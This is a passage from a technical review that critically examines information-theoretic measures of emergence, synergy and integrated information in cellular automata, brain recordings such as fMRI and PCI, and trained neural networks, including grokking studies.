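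The same applies to their simulated flock, whose V was the position of its centre. The ten birds followed the same three rules as in the later flocking study by Madalina Sas and colleagues. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance, with 25 runs of 5,000 steps at each setting, and found a positive Ψ only in the middle of the range, where flocks form and break up. With strong avoidance, Ψ was not positive because the flock's centre became hard to predict. Without avoidance, the centre was easy to predict, but the individual birds' information about it added up to more than the centre's own.

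The intermediate peak matches what Anil Seth found in 2010 with a measure based on Granger causality, and most observers would say the flocking is most interesting there. But Sas and colleagues found a positive Ψ for strongly avoidant birds as well, and their correction made the score for the rigid flock positive, so the location of the peak depends partly on the estimator. Rosas and colleagues reduced each bird to one number, the change in its distance from the middle of the space. The centre of a flock cannot be calculated from those distances alone, so the simulation does not strictly meet the theory's requirement that V depend only on the recorded parts. Information missing from the parts could raise Ψ.

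### Local measures that need no template

Local measures don't require choosing a macro variable. They give a value to every cell at every step, rather than one number for the whole system, so a researcher can plot the values as a picture and see what stands out.

Cosma Shalizi and colleagues introduced local statistical complexity in 2006. It uses light cones. A cell's past light cone contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains every later cell that it could influence. Past cones are sorted into causal states by what they predict about the future cone, just as past sequences are in the ordinary version. The local value is then:

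local complexity = −log₂ p(causal state of this cell at this step)

Cells in rare causal states score high. If one kind of glider puts one cell in a thousand into a particular causal state, those cells score about 10 bits. The background of rule 110 repeats every 14 cells, so its cells fall into 14 equally common states and score about 3.8 bits if the background fills nearly the whole row. The gliders therefore show up brightly against an even background. Pure noise scores low, as it does with ordinary statistical complexity.

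Shalizi and colleagues applied this filter to elementary automata and to cyclic automata, which form rotating spirals. It picked out the spirals, the particles and the regular domains between particles, although nobody had specified their shapes. A second filter, which measured how far a small change at one cell would spread, found much the same structures.

In 2008 Joseph Lizier, Mikhail Prokopenko and Albert Zomaya did something similar with transfer entropy. The local version asks how much a neighbour's state improved the prediction of one particular event:

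local transfer = log₂ [ p(next state | own past and neighbour) / p(next state | own past) ]

In a regular background, a cell's own past predicts its next state, so the neighbour adds almost nothing and the local transfer is near zero. When a glider arrives, the cell's actual next state might have a probability of only 0.01 given its past, but be certain given both its past and the neighbour's state. The local transfer is then log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits. The value is negative when the neighbour's state makes the actual outcome less likely.

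Lizier and colleagues found the highest values at gliders and at domain walls, the moving boundaries between regions whose patterns are out of step. This supported an old conjecture that such particles carry information across a cellular automaton. The result is also the best evidence from these systems that a measure can find known objects without being given a description of them.

The user still has to choose how much of each cell's past to use. If the history is too short, it does not determine where the cell is in the background's cycle, and the neighbours seem to transfer information even where nothing is moving. The output is a map of bright cells, and the user must also decide which of them form one object.

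Larger systems also have too many possible past light cones to count. In an elementary automaton, the states of seven cells three steps ago determine everything in the past light cone since then, so at most 128 different cones can occur. In the Game of Life, the cone depends on 49 cells, which allows about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible cones. A program that counts how often each one occurs will never encounter most of them. Researchers have mainly used local measures to find persistent patterns in space and time, and *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes applying these measures to artificial neural networks as an open problem.

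### When emergence is the opposite of self-organisation

The measures that Gershenson and Fernández propose require much less computation. They define emergence as the new information that a process produces, and self-organisation as the reduction in information. I is the entropy of the symbols in a string, from 0 to 1, and the process starts from a random string, for which I = 1. Then:

emergence E = I

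self-organisation S = 1 − I

complexity C = 4 × E × S

An automaton that turns every cell off has S = 1 and E = 0, and one that leaves the row looking random has E = 1 and S = 0. As one value rises, the other falls, and complexity is highest when they are equal.

Under these definitions, a system can be more emergent only by being less organised, yet most people would call a school of fish both. The formulas also don't account for the order of the cells' states or for interactions between cells. If each cell is alive with probability 0.11, independently of the others, I is 0.5 and C reaches its maximum of 1. The background of rule 110 repeats perfectly, but because eight of every 14 cells are live, it has E = 0.985 and S = 0.015, almost the same values as for coin tosses.

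Gershenson and Fernández recognise that their measures depend on the scale of observation. They give the example of the string 10101010, which has the highest possible information when read one symbol at a time and none when read in pairs, since every pair is the same. They recommend computing the measures at several scales. This exposes the regularity of a short cycle, but the user has to reach the right block length, which is 14 cells for rule 110. The measures describe how varied a pattern looks at a given scale, but not whether a larger object predicts or causes anything.

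### Autonomy in evolved automata

Gliders are patterns that a measure can detect, but they have no task at which to succeed or fail. Albantakis compared measures on automata that did have a task. These were small simulated agents called Markov brains, whose wiring and logic gates change by mutation and selection. Each had up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motor units, and had to follow a path with signs for left and right turns.

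The task had three versions. In the easiest, the signs always had the same meaning. In the other two, which used two and four signs, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent did best by working them out and remembering them. Albantakis ran 50 separate evolutions for each version and kept the final agents that completed every path. This left 50 agents from the easiest version, 31 from the two-sign version and 16 from the four-sign version, 97 in all.

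She then computed measures of how far each agent determined its own states, how separate it was from its surroundings and how far its actions came from within. Several were closely correlated:

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Information that the agent's state gives about its next state, and the entropy of its states | 0.99 |
| EI, and autonomy measured by intervention | 0.93 |
| Autonomy measured by observation, and information about the next state | 0.85 |
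| EI, and information about the next state | 0.78 |
| Autonomy measured by observation, and autonomy measured by intervention | 0.70 |

"Autonomy" here means how much the agent's own state determines its next state, beyond what its last four sensor readings determine. One version uses the states that occurred during the task, and the other uses states that the experimenter set at random.

Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics. The agents contain no randomness, so the information in the first row has to track entropy closely. For these agents, EI is identical to the interventional autonomy measure computed with one sensor reading instead of four. The third correlation comes largely from differences between the tasks, since observed autonomy barely varied among agents with the same task, staying near zero bits for the fixed signs and about 1 bit for the changing ones. Albantakis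 interprets that bit as the agent's memory of what the signs mean, and notes that it might vanish if the calculation included more past sensor readings. In that case the measure mainly reflects the demands of the task.

The share of an agent's actions that its hidden units directly caused did not correlate with any other proposed measure of autonomy. Integrated information, Φ, had no clear relation to whether information flowed in from the sensors. Agents with and without loops among their hidden units completed every path in all three versions, although Φ is zero by definition for those without loops.

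The comparison shows that equally successful agents can have very different causal scores. Albantakis concludes that autonomy depends on how a system does something as well as on what it does. This conclusion assumes that the causal scores measure autonomy. The comparison cannot show whether any measure tracks task performance, because she kept only agents that completed the task. The causal scores would be more convincing if they predicted something that does not follow from their definitions, such as how well an agent copes with damage or an unfamiliar task.

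*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* extends related measures to agents that learn by trial and error, and splits each score with PID. The scores agreed with an intuitive understanding of autonomy in several environments, though this is a weak test. Perturbing the agents also gave some evidence that the scores indicate how much an agent relies on its memory and how much on its surroundings.

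### Catalytic networks before self-replication

In *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (July 2026), Pigozzi and Levin tried to predict and control an outcome in a standard model of the origin of life, which simulates clumps of molecules. The molecules come in 100 types, which speed up one another's entry into the clump to varying degrees. A clump grows from 40 molecules to 80 and then splits, and the simulation follows one half after each split, for 100 generations. Some clumps settle into a mixture that recurs after each split. These clumps count as self-replicators in the model, although they contain no genes.

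Pigozzi and Levin tracked Φʳ, a version of integrated information calculated by dividing the system into two parts. Over 100 runs, Φʳ had no overall trend, but it spiked suddenly in most runs. It was positively correlated with self-replication in 73 runs, significantly so in 54. They then trained a small neural network on the first quarter of each run's Φʳ scores to predict when the clump would replicate during the rest of the run. This network did better than networks trained on the molecule counts, on changes in composition or on the flows between types.

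They present this as predicting the first appearance of replicators, but their figures conflict on when that happened. For the runs without intervention, they put the time to the first replicator at 37% on average, with wide variation between runs. They also report that the clumps in those runs spent 88% of their steps self-replicating, which would leave at most 12% for the time before the first replicator, so the two figures cannot both be shares of the whole run. If the 37% figure is right, some replicators first appeared in the part that the network had to predict. If the 88% figure is right, the first replicator had usually appeared within the quarter that the network received as input, and the network mainly predicted when replication would stop and resume.

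The intervention experiment is stronger evidence. After each split, a program tried every possible addition or removal of a molecule and made the change that raised Φʳ the most. In a second set of runs it made the change that lowered Φʳ the most, and a third set had no interventions.

| Runs | Steps spent as a replicator | Share of steps | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φʳ raised | 874 | 88% | 0.52 |
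| No intervention | 716 | 88% | 0.38 |
| Φʳ lowered | 559 | 80% | 0.42 |

Consistency is the correlation between the clump's compositions at successive steps. Raising Φʳ made replicators last longer and change less. Pigozzi and Levin also claim in their discussion that it made self-replication more probable than in the runs without intervention, but the overall share was 88% in both. The share rose over the generations in the runs with raised Φʳ, and it was higher by the end. They also write that lowering Φʳ worsened every property they measured, but consistency was slightly higher than without intervention.

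Since both kinds of intervention altered the clumps, interference alone does not explain why their effects differed. But the molecule that raises Φʳ the most may also have another effect, such as strengthening catalysis within the clump, and that could be what helps the replicators. Further runs could test this with molecules chosen for their catalytic effect, regardless of Φʳ.

An independent group would be well placed to run it. Pigozzi and Levin declare that the company Astonishing Labs, which Levin co-founded and holds shares in, funded the research and has certain rights to inventions that come from it. They say they will release their code when the paper is published.

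## Recordings from brains

For a brain, unlike a cellular automaton, researchers have only a finite, noisy recording of some of the parts. A transition matrix for 64 electrodes that each read "high" or "low" would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, but an hour of recording at 120 readings per second covers at most 432,000 of them. Researchers have therefore mostly used measures that need only a few variables at a time, and have had to estimate even those measures.

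### Estimating a score

The usual shortcut is to assume that the signals are Gaussian (normally distributed). The mutual information between two such signals depends only on their correlation r:

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits of mutual information. For two brain regions at two moments, six correlations determine every information term, and a fifteen-minute scan is long enough to estimate all six.

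The shortcut detects only linear relationships. If we applied it to the two coins whose matching persists, every correlation between present and future would be zero, and so would the estimated synergy. Gaussian synergy arises in other ways, such as when two noisy signals together predict the future better than the stronger one does alone.

Short recordings inflate estimates of information, because two unrelated signals almost never have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample, and any correlation, positive or negative, counts as information. Ψ subtracts one of these inflated estimates for each part, so it tends to be too low. Synergy tends to be too high because the joint terms involve more correlations than the single ones and are therefore more inflated.

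### A movement decoder in macaque cortex

In their 2020 paper, Rosas and colleagues calculated Ψ for existing recordings of macaques performing a reaching task. The parts were the signals from 64 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere, and a motion-capture system tracked the right wrist. The wrist's position could not be the macro variable V, because V must depend only on the recorded parts, and the wrist's position also depends on brain activity that the electrodes miss.

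Rosas and colleagues used a decoder, a program that estimates the wrist's position from the electrode readings at the same moment. The decoder condensed the 64 signals into 20 weighted sums, then fitted a nonlinear regression for each of the three spatial dimensions. They trained it on 60% of the data and calculated the scores on the rest, using the decoder's output as V.

With a time step of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275, while Γ, the most information V carried about the next state of any one electrode, was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for steps of up to about 0.2 seconds. Rosas and colleagues concluded that the movement-related information is an emergent feature of cortical activity and may be largely decoupled from individual electrodes.

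Ψ can be positive without any connection between the electrodes, as it was for the ten animals that ignored one another. For example, suppose 64 unrelated Gaussian signals each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps. If V consists of three independent weighted sums of these signals, Ψ is about 1.8 bits.

As a control, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the wrist positions in time, trained a new decoder on them and recalculated Ψ. This decoder had learned nothing about movement, but its output still retained any persistence in the electrode signals. Its Ψ was significantly lower than the original decoder's, so the original score can't be explained just by combining electrode signals in a similar way.

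But shuffling also removes the smoothness of the wrist's path. A decoder trained on a smooth path may favour slowly changing signals, whose past values predict their future values well whether or not they relate to movement. Training a decoder on the real path, shifted in time by several minutes, would test whether this happens. Rosas and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept.

The division into parts is also uncertain. An electrode can pick up a mixture of several sources in the brain, and Rosas and colleagues list how this mixing affects their measures as an open question. As with the relabelled coins, a different division could change the score even if the brain stayed the same.

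### Redundancy and synergy across the human cortex

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 100 people at rest. These scans track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They divided each brain into 232 regions and applied ΦID to every pair of regions, which required no macro variable. They used minimum mutual information (MMI) as the redundancy function. Of ΦID's 16 portions, they kept the redundancy and the synergy that persist from one moment to the next.

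They then ranked the regions twice, by total redundancy with all other regions and by total synergy, and subtracted one rank from the other. A region that ranks 200th for synergy and 50th for redundancy, counting up from the lowest, scores +150. The result is a gradient:

| Relatively more redundant | Relatively more synergistic |
|---|---|
| Regions for touch and movement | Default mode network, active when the mind wanders or recalls |
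| Most visual regions | Fronto-parietal network, involved in planning and control |
| Salience network, which responds to important events | Orbitofrontal cortex and temporal poles |

The claim that synergy "dominates" the association areas, where the brain combines different kinds of information, is therefore about ranks. Luppi and colleagues point out that a positive score means a region's balance leans towards synergy compared with the rest of the brain, not that the region has more synergy than redundancy.

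Redundancy was stronger within established brain networks and between regions with a direct anatomical connection, while synergy was stronger between networks and between regions with no direct connection. The redundancy map looked much like an ordinary map of correlations, so synergy provides most of the new information.

Luppi and colleagues compared the gradient with topics from thousands of published imaging studies. Regions towards the redundant end featured in studies of hearing, vision and motion, and those towards the synergistic end in studies of memory, social cognition and cognitive control. But the volunteers were resting, so the link between synergy and thinking is inferred from where in the brain the synergy was. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, a study of artificial networks, proposes testing the link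 more directly by measuring synergy while people perform tasks of varying difficulty.

Electrode recordings complicate the division between sensory and association areas. In *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, five marmosets heard sequences of tones with occasional surprises. Signals carried synergistic information about the surprises even at the lower stages of the auditory cortex, which shows that a sensory area can be highly synergistic with respect to a particular target. This is compatible with the human gradient, which is relative and concerns the brain's own future rather than a sound. According to *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, few studies have examined redundancy and synergy across the whole brain, so there is little to compare the gradient with. *A Brain-like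 Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the layers of language models.

### Humans and macaques

Luppi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 19 scans of ten awake macaques. For each pair of regions, they divided synergy and redundancy by the total information the pair carried about its future. Synergy made up a larger share in humans than in macaques, while redundancy made up the same share in both. The prefrontal cortex leaned towards redundancy in macaques but was among the most synergistic areas in humans.

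The human and macaque scans differed in several ways that could affect the result. The human scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds and the macaque scanner every 2.6 seconds, so Luppi and colleagues used a model of the human brain to simulate scans at the slower rate. They applied the same frequency filter to both species' scans and divided the human brain into 83 regions to match the 82 in the macaque atlas. The two species differed more in synergy than in the average correlation between regions, so a difference in overall correlation is less likely to explain the result.

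A further comparison used brain images of 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans. Cortical areas that are relatively larger in humans tended to lie towards the synergistic end of the gradient. This fits the idea that human evolution favoured synergy, but the evidence is a correlation between two maps, and association areas differ from sensory areas in many ways besides synergy.

### Confounds and controls

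The most serious confound is autocorrelation, the tendency of a signal to resemble its own recent past. Blood oxygen changes slowly, so every region helps to predict its own near future. Under MMI, ΦID can count this persistence as synergy even when two regions have nothing to do with each other:

| Information each region carries about its own future | Total | Persistent synergy under MMI | Share |
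|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 bits | 0.6 bits | 0.6 bits | 100% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 bits | 0.6 bits | 0.2 bits | 33% |

For unrelated regions, the synergy is twice the smaller of the two amounts. The other portions, some of which are negative, add up to the rest. The share of synergy can therefore rise without any more integration between regions, either because the regions have become more similar in persistence or because the scanner records them with more similar quality.

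Luppi and colleagues tested whether persistence could explain their map. They scrambled each region's signal, preserving its autocorrelation but removing its correlations with other regions. The gradient calculated from these signals no longer matched the other features of the cortex. The match also disappeared when they replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with the redundancy ranks. These controls support the map, but they don't address the comparison between species, which depends on the share of synergy. The same scrambling could be applied to that comparison.

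Neighbouring regions also resemble one another, so two smooth maps of the brain can match by chance. The standard control is to rotate one map around the cortex thousands of times and count how often an equally good match appears. The gradient's correlation of 0.40 with a measure of sugar metabolism remained significant under this test, but its correlation with synapse density, measured in 15 volunteers, did not.

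Head motion can make activity in distant regions appear to change together. Luppi and colleagues predicted part of the recorded signal from six measures of head position, the changes in those measures, and signals from white matter and the fluid around the brain, which should contain little neural activity. They then subtracted this prediction from the recordings. They did the same for the macaques, whose heads were held still in the scanner. Such corrections reduce the effect of motion but can't guarantee that none of it remains.

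The choice of regions matters because averaging over a larger area mixes different signals. Luppi and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with 68, 114, 308 and 360 cortical regions and report that the results held. They also recalculated the scores without the Gaussian assumption, by reducing each signal to "above average" or "below average", and got similar results.

Short recordings are harder to compensate for. A fifteen-minute scan contains about 1,200 images, but filtering out fast and slow changes leaves only about 150 independent values in each signal. Working with pairs keeps the number of quantities to estimate small, and averaging over 100 people makes the group map more stable, but neither makes one person's score reliable. Luppi and colleagues used only the first of each person's two scans, so the second could be used to check how well individual scores repeat.

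### Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness

If synergy reflects integration that matters for thought, it should fall when people lose consciousness. *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* cites evidence that synergy falls when drugs cause this loss. In 2024 Andrea Luppi and several earlier co-authors published a study of fMRI scans from 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and from 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness after brain injury.

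They used a version of integrated information, Φ, that corrects the simple version's double counting of redundancy. This version gives two unrelated persistent regions a score of 0, so it avoids the problem in the table above. Integrated information decreased within a set of highly synergistic regions, both in the volunteers under anaesthesia and in the patients, and recovered when the volunteers woke.

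The recovery is the most useful evidence because the same people served as their own comparison. The patients' brains differed from healthy brains in many ways besides consciousness, and propofol also affects breathing and blood flow, which fMRI depends on. The study found differences between groups but didn't set a score for judging whether a particular patient was conscious.

### The perturbational complexity index

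The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does provide such a score, and is the best example of a validated measure of brain organisation. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced it in 2013. They stimulate the brain and measure how complicated its response is, rather than recording only its spontaneous activity.

A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse to the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity for about the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this many times and average the responses, which removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse. They then estimate where in the cortex the response occurred and make a table of locations and times, with a 1 where activity was significantly above its pre-pulse level and a 0 elsewhere.

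A compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, then counts how many new patterns it meets while reading the table. Three strings of 16 digits show the idea:

| String | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 6 |

PCI divides this count by the approximate count for a random table of the same size with the same proportion of 1s:

PCI = c log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L the number of entries in the table, and H the entropy of an entry. The index is high only if the response is both widespread and varied. It is low if the pulse affects only a small area, since most entries are then 0, or if the whole cortex responds in unison, since the rows then repeat one another. Averaging and comparing with earlier activity help keep random noise, which also compresses badly, from raising the index.

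In the 2013 study, healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under anaesthetics that abolish consciousness. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a threshold using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, some healthy and some with brain injuries. The group included people who had been unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine but described experiences afterwards. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error.

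Perfect separation is weaker evidence when researchers choose the threshold using the same people. A stronger test was to apply the threshold unchanged to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were minimally conscious, meaning that they showed inconsistent but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. PCI was above the threshold in 36 of the 38, a sensitivity of 94.7%. With so few patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

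The other 43 patients were in a vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness. Nine scored above the threshold. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. The patients couldn't report whether they were conscious, so the study can't establish how often PCI wrongly indicates consciousness in such patients.

Dmitry Sinitsyn and colleagues tested the same threshold on 24 new patients in 2020. Some of the original researchers were co-authors. PCI exceeded the threshold in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, a sensitivity of 92%, and in 4 of 11 patients without signs of awareness. Across both studies, it was above the threshold in 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients. In 2019, Renzo Comolatti (later Hoel's co-author) and colleagues published a faster version of PCI, which is computed directly from the electrode signals without estimating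 where in the cortex they came from.

PCI succeeds partly because its developers set out to measure something easier than emergence. Its scores have to agree with something that people can report, and readers can check whether they do. Using it doesn't require comparing a macro variable with its parts or claiming that a larger scale has causal powers of its own. No comparable standard exists for Ψ or for synergy in a resting brain, because nobody knows independently what the right score would be.

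Stimulation also lets researchers separate the effects of the pulse from activity that was already under way, because they know when the pulse arrived. Like PCI, effective information depends on setting the system's state, but it requires setting every state with equal probability. PCI uses a much more limited intervention, a single pulse at a few places on the cortex, which is possible in a patient.

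### The adversarial collaboration of 2025

Integrated information theory inspired PCI, but the index's usefulness doesn't prove the theory, because other theories of consciousness also predict that a conscious brain will respond in a widespread and varied way. To compare integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, supporters of each agreed on an experiment whose outcomes they would interpret differently. According to workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central role.

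The Cogitate Consortium ran the experiment and published the results in 2025. Both sides had committed to their predictions before the consortium collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The consortium recorded 120 of them with fMRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (which detects the magnetic fields of neural activity) and 34 with electrodes that surgeons had already implanted to treat epilepsy.

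Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the person saw the image. The consortium found the sustained activity but not the sustained synchronisation. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, as the content of consciousness changed. That burst was largely absent, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features of what people saw, such as the direction a face was turned. Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on others that its supporters had considered important.

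The consortium never calculated Φ, because the exact quantity is impossible to compute for a human brain. The theory's supporters had to derive their predictions from further assumptions, including where in the cortex Φ should be high and what that would look like in a recording. Even finding the predicted synchronisation would not have been a measurement of Φ. It did not appear, which could mean that the theory was wrong, that one of these assumptions was wrong or that the recordings were not sensitive enough.

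Validating a measure requires a different kind of experiment from testing a theory. Researchers have to calculate the measure for many cases whose state they know by other means, fix a threshold, and check whether that threshold holds for new cases. PCI passed this test, but the result did not settle which theory of consciousness is right. The adversarial collaboration tested two theories and did not validate any measure. To pass an equivalent test, Ψ and synergy would have to predict something about individual people that simpler measures miss, such as who will regain consciousness, using a threshold chosen on other patients.

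## Measurements and ablations in trained neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. In a network, unlike in a brain, researchers can read every unit exactly, save the state at any stage of training and switch off any part. They can therefore check whether a measure of emergence changes before performance does, and whether the parts identified by the measure are the ones that performance depends on.

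### Effective information in deep networks

In an early attempt, *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020), Marrow, Michaud and Hoel calculated effective information (EI) one layer at a time. They replaced a layer's usual input with uniformly random noise and measured the mutual information between the noise and the layer's output.

They also divided the result into components. As an illustration, suppose a very small layer has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a single unit that adds them.

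- If an experimenter randomises one input and holds the other at 0, the sum reveals the random input exactly. Each connection carries 1 bit when tested alone, so the layer's sensitivity is 2 bits.
- If both inputs are random, each obscures the other and shares only 0.5 bits with the sum, 1 bit in total. The missing 1 bit is the layer's degeneracy (a different quantity from the degeneracy of a transition matrix).
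- The two inputs together share 1.5 bits with the sum. The extra 0.5 bits is a form of integrated information.

Marrow and colleagues plotted each layer's sensitivity against its degeneracy and found that a network's layers followed different paths during training. They reasoned that a network's response to unfamiliar inputs must depend on its causal structure, so these measures might help explain generalisation. They did not show that any particular score predicts generalisation.

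The objection to uniform interventions is especially relevant to trained networks, because a deep layer normally receives only the patterns that earlier layers produce, and uniform noise looks nothing like them. EI might therefore change during training because of how the layer treats inputs it will never receive.

### Synergy before grokking

Grokking offers a clearer test of timing, because the network memorises its training examples early and starts answering new ones correctly much later. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for signs of this change inside a small network. It learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums.

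The network had 250 hidden units, too many to examine in every combination. Clauw and colleagues grouped units with similar activity into ten clusters and calculated the O-information, the balance between redundancy and synergy, for every combination of two or more clusters. They recorded the most negative value as the network's synergy and the most positive as its redundancy. They trained each version of the network five times.

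The course of training depended on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. With weak weight decay, they identified five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises |

Accuracy on new sums increased in the last phase, so synergy rose before the network generalised and fell as it did so. But synergy also rose much earlier, in the emergence phase, and then fell without the network having generalised. Anyone using synergy to predict generalisation would have had to decide whether that first rise was an early warning or a false alarm. With stronger weight decay, synergy rose only once, and decoupling followed immediately.

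Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts whether a network will grok. They compared seven settings of weight decay and initial weight size. Synergy peaked early in the three that led to grokking, and was lower or soon collapsed in the other four. The sample is small, and the failures came from extreme settings. Very strong weight decay, for instance, can shrink the weights so far that a network cannot learn, and the size of the weights would then also predict the failure. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and statistical tests.

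Clauw and colleagues also tested whether synergy causes generalisation. They extracted the clusters with the highest synergy during the emergence phase, set all the other units to zero and trained the extracted part alone. With strong weight decay, it grokked sooner than the full network. However, the units they had left out performed nearly as well when trained by themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the synergistic units were special. They propose a better test in which the synergistic units are switched off at random during training to see whether grokking still occurs.

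That experiment would also test Riedl and Rosas's prediction that suppressing synergy delays generalisation but not memorisation. They also predict that synergy rises sharply at the transition, which fits these results only partly, because synergy was already falling when accuracy rose.

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) found a shift towards redundancy at the grokking transition. A tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, learned to classify pictures of clothing. The O-information of its output scores became positive, indicating redundancy, around the eighth or ninth pass through the training data. On a second task, classifying images that record many wavelengths of light, the O-information stayed negative and the model generalised poorly.

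This agrees with the decoupling phase, but Clauw and colleagues examined hidden units, whereas the tensor-network study examined the scores for the possible answers. Those scores become more tightly linked as a classifier improves, because a high score for "shoe" goes with low scores for everything else. Redundancy among the outputs may therefore be another sign of accuracy without explaining how the network achieved it.

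### Ψ while a network learns to forecast

The most direct test of Rosas's causal emergence during training is Rajpal and Goodman's *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (July 2026). They trained a network to predict the next step of a signal with ten channels. Each signal came from a system with only three variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz equations. They randomly mixed the three variables into ten channels and added noise. They trained the network on three systems and tested it on three others.

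The input went to a reservoir, a set of 500 interconnected units with fixed weights. The reservoir's activity passed through a small trainable layer, called a bottleneck, and then to a readout that made the forecast. The network could learn its training data without the bottleneck, but needed it to forecast new mixtures of the same systems and new systems. The network did best when the bottleneck had ten units, the same number as the input channels, although the activity in those units was still essentially three-dimensional.

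To calculate Ψ, Rajpal and Goodman treated the 500 reservoir units as the parts and a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck's activity as the macro variable V. They repeated the calculation after each of 100 epochs, or rounds of training.

The prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then climbed to its highest value. Ψ therefore moved in the wrong direction at first, when the forecasts were already improving, and its later rise did not precede any sudden change in performance. Rajpal and Goodman call the two periods memorisation and generalisation and relate the turning point to grokking, but grokking is defined by a late jump in performance, which did not occur here. Ψ did turn before another information measure, which compares how much information the summary retains about the reservoir with how much it provides about the correct forecast. This makes Ψ an earlier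 signal than that measure, but does not show that it gives early warning of changes in performance.

The curves show Ψ divided by its absolute value after the first epoch. If Ψ begins at −100 bits and ends at −50, the plotted value rises from −1 to −0.5. Another network whose Ψ goes from −20 to −16 ends at −0.8 on the plot, so it appears less emergent than the first network although its Ψ is higher. The scaling preserves the sign of Ψ and the direction of its change within one network, but it hides the size of the score in bits and makes comparisons between networks unreliable. The finding that harder tasks produced more emergence is affected by this problem because it compares scaled scores.

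The sign of Ψ also matters, because a negative value is inconclusive. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems, but argue that a less negative score still indicates more emergence. That doesn't follow from the theory, because Ψ counts information shared between units more than once, so the score can rise when there is less double counting. Suppose V carries 3 bits about its own future throughout, while the sum of what each of the 500 units carries about V's future falls from 103 bits to 53. Ψ rises from −100 to −50, but the units may only have become less redundant with one another as sources of information about V.

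The reservoir's weights are fixed, so training changed only the summary used as V. Ψ therefore rose because the network settled on a different summary of the same 500 units, not because the units became organised. The result still suggests a way to obtain a macro variable without choosing one by hand. Riedl and Rosas mention other work that uses Ψ as a training target for this purpose.

After training, Rajpal and Goodman compared the two terms of Ψ with prediction error. Networks whose V predicted itself better had lower errors, which is unsurprising in networks trained to predict. For a given level of self-prediction, networks had lower errors when the individual units carried less information about V. This fits the idea that a distributed representation generalises better. Without adjusting for self-prediction, however, networks had lower errors when the units carried more information about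 V. When two quantities are closely related, such reversals need confirmation in new data. Rajpal and Goodman say it remains unclear whether generalisation requires emergence.

They also analysed recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of eight rats that learned a maze over eight sessions. For each session they trained a separate network to predict the rat's position and speed from its neurons, and computed Ψ from that network's bottleneck. Ψ again fell and then rose, and reached its minimum before the prediction error did. But the error also rose in the final sessions, so the rise in Ψ preceded worse predictions, whereas in the artificial network Ψ had risen while predictions improved. The similar shape of the curves is therefore weak evidence that they reflect the same process.

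In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Hanna Tolle and colleagues used artificial evolution to study reservoir networks. They found a link in both directions between how well the networks predict and how emergent their dynamics are. Selecting networks is closer to an experiment than watching one network learn, though selection can change other properties at the same time.

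### A synergistic core in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads that move information between tokens. Some also use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

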